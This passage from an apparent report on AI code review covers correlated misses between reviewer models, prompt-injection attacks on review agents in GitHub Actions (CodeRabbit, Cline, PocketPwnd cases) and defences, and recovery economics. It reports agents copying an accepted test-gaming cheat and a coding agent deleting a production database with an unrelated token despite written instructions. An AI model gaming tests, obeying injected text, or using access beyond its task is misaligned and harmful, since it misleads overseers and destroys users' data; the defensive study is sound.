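| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76% | 84% | 76% | 81% |

Overall, the models did slightly better on the users' code. That difference came from the two OpenAI models, while Claude did better on the code that OpenAI's older models had written. This would be expected if models from the same developer share blind spots, but each gap is a difference of only a few flaws. Some of the users' code may also have originally come from an AI.

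GPT-4.1 missed 10 of the 56 flaws and Claude missed 11, and they had 8 misses in common. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 2 in common. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which come from the same maker, also had 8 in common. In this small sample, choosing a model from a different maker didn't clearly reduce the number of shared misses.

The models shared false alarms too. One file contained a single harmless line that wrote a message to an error log. All three models reported that the line had a format-string vulnerability, which would let an attacker control how the program builds its messages. A vote among them would have confirmed the false finding.

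### Reviewing in a new session

The simplest remedy is to have the same model review the change in a new session, without the conversation in which it wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models on tasks that included deciding whether to approve pull requests, and found that they often rated work more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The bias was strongest for work the model had just produced, and weak or absent for work by people or other models.

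A new session should remove this leniency, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. If Claude convinced itself while writing the refund code that gift vouchers didn't matter, a fresh copy might notice that they do. But if Claude wrongly believes that the card processor ignores duplicate refund requests, the fresh copy will too.

There is less reason to worry that a model will recognise and favour its own code once it can no longer see the conversation in which it wrote that code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found only one clear case of favouritism, by Claude Haiku, and it disappeared when the researchers removed differences in surface style.

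*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found little benefit from having a model review its own work in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and added five errors to each. It scored 28.6 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall when it reviewed them in a new session, and 27.1 per cent when it reviewed them in the session where it had written them. That difference could easily be due to chance. However, the model also didn't see the original request in the new session, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

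### Adding a model from another maker

Song also compared pairs of reviews. Two new-session reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the 150 errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The scoring program may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and Claude often wrote its reviews in English. In the mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors, somewhat more than the about 54 expected if their misses had been independent.

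In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets without running the code, and returned each program unchanged or corrected.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
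| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two-thirds of its own failures, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes on a second look. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired no more of them than Claude did, and it broke 13 that had worked. A reviewer that only comments wouldn't have done that damage directly, but a tool that automatically applies the reviewer's fixes could. These results suggest that the reviewer's skill matters at least as much as which company made it.

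The developer who blogs as paddo is more enthusiastic. For *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), paddo searched five weeks of logs for cases where Codex, Grok or Gemini had reviewed a change after Claude. The second model found at least one serious bug in 29 of the 51 reviews. Codex and Grok independently found one of these bugs, a refund that the program counted twice after a payment request timed out.

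paddo calls the figures "a signal, not a benchmark", and lists several problems with them. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Claude had reviewed at a medium effort setting. Some of the bugs were new, because developers had added code between the two reviews. A small model extracted the counts, and paddo only spot-checked them. About a quarter of the second models' findings were also wrong, according to Claude, which checked them all.

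The logs also lack a comparison with a second review by Claude, which would probably have found some of the same bugs. paddo's tests of how well models write code give a better reason to mix models. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. But on another task, no model from any maker succeeded.

A second strong model from another maker seems worth its modest cost, though it will help less than its own accuracy suggests. The benefit also depends on the two reviewers using different models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that public records usually identify only the review product, not the model behind it. A team that buys two products could be paying for the same model twice.

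How a team combines the models also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. It is hard to know which lone dissenter to believe on a legal question, but an agent can often write a test that shows whether a reported bug in code is real. A team should therefore let any model raise a finding and then test it, instead of requiring the models to agree.

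### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Agents also read each other's work and can pick up bad habits from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem where one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

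Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in a shared record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

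In one experiment, an AI reviewer running on the same model as the other agents decided what to accept, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This supports same-model review because it shows that a model inclined to copy a cheat can still recognise one when asked to judge it. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated, even though the record nearly always showed that the reviewer had rejected it.

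Merging a change into a shared code base also marks it as accepted. If an AI reviewer approves a function that passes its tests by recognising their inputs, later agents may copy that approach, much as Codex copied bad patterns in OpenAI's million-line experiment.

After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, but 82 per cent did when the record labelled it as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. It is therefore better to catch a cheat before the merge than to revert it afterwards. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests.

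Starting a new session reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had started with an empty record.

Vaid didn't test whether reviewers become more lenient after seeing another reviewer's approval. Some probably would, and Song describes a small pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them. A team can avoid this by having each reviewer finish before it sees what the others found.

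### Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement

A fairly weak check can be valuable if its misses are unrelated to the AI reviewer's. Suppose the shop's AI reviewer misses 20 per cent of defects and a rule-based scanner misses 60 per cent, independently. Together they miss 12 per cent. Replacing the scanner with a second AI reviewer that misses only 20 per cent would give the same result if the two reviewers' misses had a correlation of 0.5.

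In Belozerov and colleagues' study, scanners had necessarily detected all six of the flaws that none of the three models found, because the researchers used scanners to locate the flaws. The study therefore can't show what the scanners missed, but it does show that a fixed rule can catch flaws that several strong models overlook. The scanners' findings also overlapped much less than the models' did. None of the four scanners found even half of the 56 flaws, and for 49 of them only one scanner raised a warning. The main drawback was false alarms, since the researchers had to check 141 warnings by hand to confirm the 56 flaws.

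Running the code also gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on what it already believes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches that looked right but were wrong. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a demonstration, such as an input and the output it produced. But 163 other reviews described a specific concern about how the code worked and passed the patch anyway. Since these reviewers had already noticed a possible problem, requiring someone to test every such concern before approval may help more in these cases than a second opinion.

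Tests are only as independent as the person or model that decided what the correct result should be. If one agent writes the refund code and its tests, both may leave out vouchers. The tests for the Bun port were stronger because people had settled the expected results before the agents began.

A formal proof can cover every possible input. The shop could write a precise rule that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid, and a proof checker would verify that the code follows it. An AI can safely write the proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow logically. This could catch a double refund that every AI reviewer had missed. But the proof depends on assumptions about outside systems such as the card processor, and it wouldn't reveal that voucher money goes to the wrong place unless someone had specified where it should go.

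An insulin pump maker that uses several different kinds of check can't just multiply their miss rates to find the chance that a deadly defect gets through, because that assumes the checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. The same difficulty applies to reviewers, because defects that get past every check should be too rare to count in any practical trial. The manufacturer should still use different kinds of check, but it can't know exactly how much safer they make the pump.

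## The review tool as a security risk

Ordinary defects in an insulin pump's code get past the manufacturer's checks only by accident, but an attacker searches for gaps between those checks and can also attack the review tool itself. Taking over the tool may give the attacker access to every repository it can reach, whereas getting a bad change past review compromises a single program.

### What a review tool can reach

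In a public repository, anyone can open a pull request or an issue (a bug report or request), and an AI reviewer may read all of it. The reviewer needs credentials, such as a key for the language model and a token for posting comments. Many reviewers run project tests or rule-based analysers on the change, so a stranger's code may run on the machine that holds those credentials. A commercial reviewer does this for thousands of customers, and some can write to their customers' repositories.

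Customers may also grant more access than a review needs. Anthropic's Code Review reads the code and writes only comments and a check result, but the GitHub app that customers install for it requests broader permissions, which other Claude features also use.

Some teams instead run an agent themselves in GitHub Actions, the platform's service for CI and other automated jobs. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent for this service, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's. These agents often combine what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

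### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate could hide a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model might do so.

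Databases had a similar problem, and engineers largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for data such as a name. Developers prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the data, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives its instructions, the pull request and the comments as one sequence of text. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train the model to ignore instructions in them, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

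David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that outsiders can trick into using its authority for them.

Newer models resist attacks better. Isbarov and colleagues attacked real agents in temporary GitHub repositories. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attempt, while some attacks succeeded against older models from both companies and against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the researchers ran each attack only five times. An attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43 per cent, and a real attacker can keep trying. Attackers can also use prompt injection to mislead an AI reviewer about the code under review.

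### CodeRabbit and a million repositories

The most serious published case involved a rule-based analyser, not prompt injection. CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer that also runs dozens of these analysers on its customers' code. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how the security firm Kudelski Security used a free trial to run its own code on CodeRabbit's production servers. One of the analysers could load and run code from a pull request, and CodeRabbit was running that analyser outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant for untrusted code.

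The server held keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the login details for CodeRabbit's database, and the private key of its GitHub app. With the app's key, an attacker could have read customers' private code, changed it, or replaced their published downloads with malware. Amiet says one million repositories were exposed. That figure comes from CodeRabbit's website and probably includes repositories on other platforms, so the GitHub key may have given access to fewer. But customers had installed the app more than 80,000 times. Amiet confirmed the access on a few accounts and then stopped.

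CodeRabbit's AI correctly warned of a critical security risk in the malicious pull request while CodeRabbit's own server was running the request's code. The weakness was in the system around the model, so a reviewer that caught every flaw would have been just as exposed.

In *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), CodeRabbit says it disabled the analyser within an hour, replaced the exposed secrets within three, and moved the analyser into the sandbox within twelve. It also added automated checks that stop any service from running outside the sandbox. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. Amiet praises the response and adds that other vendors never replied to Kudelski's reports and still had vulnerable products in August 2025.

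### Agents inside GitHub Actions

In December 2025 the security firm Aikido reported a common flaw in workflows that use AI agents. Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, says it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies and the repository for Google's own coding agent, Gemini CLI. The agent that sorted incoming issues in that repository had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change code. In a private copy of the repository, Aikido got the agent to publish test credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

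SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes an April 2026 attack that could make Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review reveal credentials in its findings. Similar attacks worked on Google's and GitHub's agents, and all three companies confirmed the problem. Anthropic blocked one command, Google added warnings to its agent's instructions, and GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Aonan Guan, who led the research, objects that the agents still have the broad access that made the attacks dangerous.

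A flaw in one supplier's agent can also spread to its customers. By default, Anthropic's agent for GitHub Actions could read and change code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Only people with write access were supposed to be able to start it, but *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a way around that check. Anthropic used the agent in the agent's own source code repository, so an attacker could have altered the agent and reached every project that relied on it. Anthropic fixed the check four days after RyotaK reported the flaw in January. A related weakness in its example workflow, which many customers had copied, took several more rounds of fixes between February and April.

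In August, researchers from Novee Security showed that attackers could take over coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* notes that customers could have inherited the weaknesses because all three companies shipped similar default settings.

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in 13,392 workflows that use AI. They confirmed by hand that outsiders could exploit 496 of them, or 3.7 per cent. Other people had already reported 153 of these, but the flaws were still there. Only a small part of this danger applies to code review, because 86.5 per cent of the cases involved text from issues and only about 10 per cent involved text from pull requests. However,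 few of the reusable components for adding AI to a workflow protect their users by default, as only 21 of 1,033 had an explicit setting for who could trigger them.

### The Cline release

These researchers stopped after demonstrating the problem. With Cline, an open-source coding tool, someone went further and published an unauthorised version to users.

Cline added a Claude agent in December 2025 to sort incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it, and it could run commands. Its GitHub permissions let it edit issues but only read the code. However, it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions, and that job held publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore tamper with the cached files and take over the publishing job. *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, the researcher who found the flaw, points out that the credentials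 for test versions could also publish the official ones.

The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, received no answer to several messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the team deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool, so the exposed one kept working. On 10 February an anonymous sender claimed to hold valid Cline credentials. The researcher told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

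A week later, someone used the surviving token to publish a version of the command-line tool that also installed another program, OpenClaw. That version stayed available for about eight hours. Users suffered little harm, because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the rest of the package was unchanged, but the intruder could have used the same token to publish malware. The researcher considers the issue agent the intruder's most obvious way in, though this is unproven.

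Cline has since removed its AI issue agents, stopped using shared caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with proof of identity that GitHub issues for each release. Rizwan concludes that letting such an agent run commands amounts to letting every GitHub user run them.

### Defences and what they prevent

Since an agent may follow a stranger's instructions, its owner has to limit what it can do. David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can read the shop's public code and comment on it, so an agent reading the stranger's pull request shouldn't be able to do much more.

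Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave GitHub's access token on the machine | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the commands the agent can run | 5 | 4 |
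| Remove the files that can hold agent instructions | 3 | 4 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| The first three defences together | 2 | 4 |
| Review only changes from trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| The first three defences and trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

Accepting only trusted authors stopped every attack because all of them came from outsiders. It also leaves outsiders without automated review, although their changes may need it most. As a middle option, Anthropic's Code Review waits for a maintainer to request the review. This reduces the number of attempts, but the maintainer may not notice an attack either.

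Blocking the agent from merging didn't stop any of the attacks, because secrets can leak as soon as the agent reads the pull request. But it does prevent a hijacked agent from putting code into the product by itself.

Read-only access should be the default. It stops a hijacked review tool from changing code or replacing downloads, though not from leaking what it can read. Google's tutorial *Supercharge Code Quality* builds a read-only review agent that GitHub Actions runs on each pull request, so the restriction is practical for a tool that only comments. The Cline case shows that limiting access to the repository isn't enough if the agent can still run commands and reach a shared cache.

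An agent should have no access to secrets while it handles an outsider's change, so that it can't leak them. GitHub already withholds a repository's secrets from changes that come from forks, unless the owner chooses a riskier trigger. Isbarov and colleagues had to switch Google's workflow to that trigger before an attack could steal the workflow's Gemini key. However, a reviewer always needs some way to pay for its model, so a team that runs its own agent can't remove every secret. A supplier can keep the model's key on its own servers instead, but CodeRabbit's keys leaked from such a server.

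Isolated execution keeps a stranger's code away from the secrets and internal networks of whoever runs the reviewer. Amiet advises vendors to assume that untrusted code will run, and to give each analyser only the files it needs, no passwords and, if possible, no network connection. Willison gives similar advice for unattended coding agents in discussing an incident involving Claude. The classifier that vets Claude's commands allowed malware to start, then blocked the clean-up after Claude detected that its machine was compromised. A sandbox limits the damage even when both the model and its safety classifier make mistakes.

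Writing code and approving it should require separate identities with separate credentials. Otherwise, an attacker who steals one key may be able to both make a change and approve it. CodeRabbit's key gave write access to code and pull requests. If the shop had used one such tool to fix its refund code and approve the fix, a thief could have changed the code and approved the change with that tool's key alone. Separate accounts add little protection if the same server holds the keys to both.

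Someone who submits a change must not be able to alter the rules for reviewing it. Like Copilot, the agents that Isbarov and colleagues tested read instruction files from the unmerged change, and trusted them as if the project's owner had written them. Deleting these files blocked most attacks, but it also removed guidance that the reviewer may need. It would be better to read the files from the main branch as it stood before the change, and to require a human code owner to approve any edit to them. This would prevent submitters from writing their own approval policy, but it wouldn't help if someone had already merged a malicious instruction file.

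Logs can reveal an intrusion early and show how far it went, though they don't prevent the first attack. David C suggests recording the model's inputs and outputs and every command it runs, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces. Cline's nightly jobs failed in suspicious ways from 31 January to 3 February, two weeks before the unauthorised release. Cline later used records to trace each published version of its editor extensions to an authorised job. But it had also relied on a management page that showed no active npm tokens even though the exposed token still worked. It now tests whether old credentials have stopped working.

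Some teams rely mainly on telling the agent to ignore suspicious instructions. Wang and colleagues consider this insufficient because the same model processes both the warning and the attack.

### Depending on one supplier

A review service can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic's Code Review is only advisory, so changes go ahead without it during an outage. A team's own blocking script may not stop them either. A review that crashes may not publish a count of findings, and a script that treats a missing count as zero will let the change through.

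If a change needs the AI's approval, an outage stops the merge instead. This is safer, but the queue can grow quickly. Anthropic reached roughly 17,000 merges a day in early September. At that rate, a three-hour outage would hold up about 2,000 changes if all of them needed the AI's approval. A team can switch to another model, as Cloudflare does, but it should measure the substitute's recall beforehand. It makes sense for the shop to let help-page edits wait and have a human code owner approve urgent repairs.

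The problem is worse when one company supplies both the coding agent and the reviewer. An outage can then disable both the tool that would write an urgent repair and the tool that would check it. An intruder in the supplier's systems might be able to both write a change and approve it. Customers also have to trust the supplier to report faults in its own agent's work. No published evidence suggests that any supplier reviews its own agent's work more leniently, but customers would struggle to detect such leniency. Suppliers can also change owners, as Cursor did in August, and the new owner may then control a tool with access to the customer's code.

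A second supplier reduces these risks but gives another company access to private code. The shop could limit that exposure by giving the second reviewer read-only access to only the refund code.

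## Whether fast recovery can replace checking in critical code

No combination of people, models and scanners stops every bad change, so a team also needs a way to undo the ones that get through. Supporters of lighter checking think a team that can undo mistakes in minutes should spend less time looking for them beforehand, because review delays every change and only bad changes need repair.

The Claude Code team follows this reasoning and, according to @IT, invested heavily in undoing mistakes quickly. Intercom adds that fast approval lets engineers keep releasing in small steps. Small steps also make recovery easier, because there is less new code to search when something breaks. In the first four weeks after Intercom expanded its scheme, 497 changes written by Claude went through without human approval.

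### How a team limits and undoes a bad change

A feature flag is usually the fastest way to restore the old behaviour, because an engineer can turn off the shop's cancel button without deploying anything. But turning it off doesn't reinstate orders that customers have already cancelled. The team also has to keep testing the program with the flag off, because the old behaviour may no longer work after six months of other changes.

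A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before anyone notices it, but a small group may never trigger the fault. Suppose the shop gets 20,000 orders a day and a new bug refunds one order in 500 twice. If the shop releases the change to 1 per cent of customers for a day, about 200 orders will go through it, with only about a 33 per cent chance of even one double refund. Trying the change on employees first may help even less, since few of them will cancel an order paid for with a gift voucher.

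Monitoring has to detect the fault before anyone can use the flag. Crashes and slow pages show up within minutes on a chart of error rates, but a double refund doesn't, because both refunds go through without an error. To catch it, the shop would have to monitor something that reflects the loss more directly, such as total refunds as a share of sales.

Rollback means restoring the previous version of a program. It works only if the old version can read the data the new one has written. If the new version has marked 5,000 orders "cancelled by customer" and the old one doesn't recognise that status, rolling back could break the warehouse's packing list. Careful teams therefore release a version that can read the new data before they start writing it.

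### The expected loss

A harmful miss is a harmful change that gets past every check. A team can estimate its expected loss from them as follows:

expected loss = changes × chance of a harmful miss × (damage before detection + cost of reversal)

If one change in 10,000 results in a harmful miss, 30,000 changes a day, roughly Anthropic's peak, would produce three harmful misses a day. How much they matter depends almost entirely on the bracket. The costs below are invented, but their proportions are plausible.

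| Harmful miss | Damage before detection | Cost of reversal | Three a day would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display error, undone in ten minutes | $50 | $50 | $300 |
| Deleted customer database, restored from an old backup | $200,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| Leaked key that lets a stranger copy customer records | $1 million | $10,000 to replace the key | $3.03 million |

Detecting the display error in one minute instead of ten would prevent most of the damage, but faster detection would do almost nothing to limit the loss of the database, which is gone as soon as the command runs.

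Nearly all misses will be cheap, which can mislead a team that judges its process by counting reverts. Suppose 999 misses in 1,000 are display errors and the other one deletes the database. The expected loss is then about $1,800 a day, and $1,500 of that comes from database deletions, which happen about once every eleven months. After half a year the team would have undone about 540 cheap mistakes, and there is a better than even chance that it would not have lost a database yet.

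The same arithmetic shows when human review is worth its cost. A ten-minute review by an engineer who costs $100 an hour comes to about $17. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of harmful changes and one change in 10,000 is harmful, review pays for itself only when the average harm exceeds about $560,000. That rules out help pages. If one change in 1,000 to the refund code is harmful, the threshold there falls to $56,000, which a double refund could pass in an afternoon. (This ignores whatever the reviewer learns.)

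The chance of a harmful miss is the hardest number to estimate. Vercel merged 671 changes without review and reverted none of them, but that result is consistent with a true revert rate of up to 0.6 per cent. At 30,000 changes a day, that rate would mean 180 reverts daily. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful misses is below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 unreviewed changes without a harmful miss. A very large company could merge that many in days, but it would have to wait much longer to learn whether they were harmless.

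### Harm that a revert leaves behind

Reverting a faulty change restores the code but doesn't undo the harm the change has already done, which is often the bigger problem. If the change deletes records, the team needs a backup that is recent, complete and out of reach of whatever deleted the originals. If it publishes a password, the team can replace the password but can't take back anything people copied in the meantime. Replacing a credential can also fail, as it did when Cline deleted the wrong token.

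Financial errors can be partly reversed. If a shop refunds ten thousand customers twice, it can ask them to return the second refund, and some will. Physical harm doesn't allow this kind of partial recovery. If an insulin pump delivers ten times the right dose, correcting the software may protect the next patient, but it can't undo the harm to the patient who received the overdose.

Software on other people's devices is hard to recall even when the supplier reacts quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate the update had already affected 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which engineers had to repair by hand. A fault in an automatic updater is even worse, because it can stop the updater from delivering the fix.

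Other flaws do no visible damage for months. A missing permission check produces no errors or complaints until someone exploits it. By then, hundreds of later changes may depend on the faulty code, so nobody can simply revert it, and the company may not have kept the logs that would show who got in.

### The database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, so it found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a delete command to Railway,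 the hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete production data. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup steps made the most powerful kind the easiest to create. They otherwise agree on the cause. Users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume from Railway's dashboard, but the same command sent through its programming interface took effect at once.

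Railway did recover the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports, so the deletion was reversible in a narrow sense. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The backups had seemed to disappear with the volume, and PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, before the data came back, rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

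Reviewing pull requests at PocketOS couldn't have prevented this, because the agent acted directly on the live system without opening one. It ran a destructive command despite written instructions not to do so unless asked, which is further evidence that such instructions are a weak safeguard. A token limited to web addresses would have stopped it. A careful review of Railway's API might also have helped, if the reviewer had asked why it lacked the dashboard's delay.

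A check on the agent's actions, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, might also have worked. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), that classifier missed 7 per cent of simulated attacks in tests with the research organisation Apollo Research, down from 12 per cent before improvements. That rate is still too high for the classifier to be the only safeguard when an agent can reach a customer database.

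Railway responded by making such deletions undoable. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would also wait 48 hours before taking effect, and Abdelwahab says the company delayed deleting the backups too. This protects data better than asking every agent to be careful. But someone still has to notice the deletion within those 48 hours, which is likely for a live database and much less likely for an archive that accountants open once a quarter.

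### Amazon's outages and the dispute over their cause

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. During the worst, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, covers both the press reports and the company's denials. The Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and someone had removed that phrase from the second.

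Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have. This is the only primary account of a cause, and it comes from a company that sells AI coding tools. Amazon hasn't explained the other incidents in similar detail, so nobody outside the company can tell whether review would have stopped them.

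Review might have prevented the wiki incident, but Amazon doesn't say whether the engineer's action went through it. A colleague who knew the system could have spotted the outdated advice. But a colleague or an AI reviewer who checked the change against the same wiki would have found that the two matched.

Reports also conflict about what Amazon did next. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, says junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies adding an approval requirement for engineers who use AI. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers must get two reviews and document each change before deployment. Amazon's denial and the reset could both be accurate, because a rule for critical systems can apply to all engineers, whether or not they used AI.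 Such a rule would also be more sensible than one limited to AI-assisted changes, since a bug in a checkout page does the same damage if a person wrote it.

In an earlier dispute, the Financial Times linked a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire, Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption to one service in one region but blamed a misconfigured role, meaning that someone had granted the wrong access. If that role was defined in a file that went through review, a reviewer could have caught the mistake. Otherwise the remedy, as at PocketOS, was to give the agent less access.

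In another case, the code was reviewed but a bug still got through. In March and April 2026, three product changes made Claude worse for users. One of the bugs passed "multiple human and automated code reviews", several kinds of test and use by employees, according to Anthropic's postmortem, as quoted by the vendor Tenki. Another change lowered scores on Anthropic's evaluations by 3 per cent, and the company reverted it after four days. However quick the revert itself was, users had worse answers for those four days because a slight decline is hard to notice.

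### Stability as AI use rises

If AI makes failures more common, recovery has to improve to keep losses from rising. The broadest independent evidence is DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, which linked greater use of AI to faster but less stable delivery. DORA counts delivery as less stable when more deployments need immediate repair or are themselves unplanned repairs. A survey can't show that AI was the cause, and respondents were describing the tools of 2025.

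In contrast, the study by He and colleagues found that the revert share fell slightly at the one company it examined. Both findings can be right, because DORA's covers many organisations with very different tests and release systems, and the revert share doesn't measure outages.

*30 to 70 PRs a Day* is a first-hand account from Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software. Merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and by June 2026 AI accounted for at least 82.6 per cent of new code. Incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes, so each change was about as safe as before, but customers experienced more failures. Under the expected-loss formula, Honeycomb would have to more than halve the average loss per incident to keep its expected loss from rising.

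Faros AI's figures are much more alarming. Osmani reports that, across 22,000 developers, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 per cent as teams moved from low to high AI use. That would make each change about 3.4 times as likely to be followed by an incident. Faros is a vendor, and the count depends on what each team records as an incident, so DORA's more modest finding deserves more weight.

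These measures reveal little about security, because a vulnerability causes no incident until someone exploits it. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Arms Developers With Always-On AI Security Reviews* cites two older tests. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signs of insecure practice in nearly half of the AI-written code it examined, and the security company Veracode found that 45 per cent of samples failed standard checks. Wu and colleagues' benchmark showed that the problem persists in newer models. A team that relaxed its checks because its revert rate was falling could be accumulating such flaws.

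### A circuit breaker for approvals

A circuit breaker for code review would automatically require more human approval when reverts or incidents rise. The Claude Code team doesn't have one yet, so people watch the dashboards and decide what to do. @IT reports that the team's engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval, and InfoQ also notes that it is missing.

Anthropic already uses the idea for individual commands. If the auto mode classifier blocks Claude three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, and Claude can't make progress, control goes back to the user. Meta has a similar rule that a routine loses automatic review after a recent production incident.

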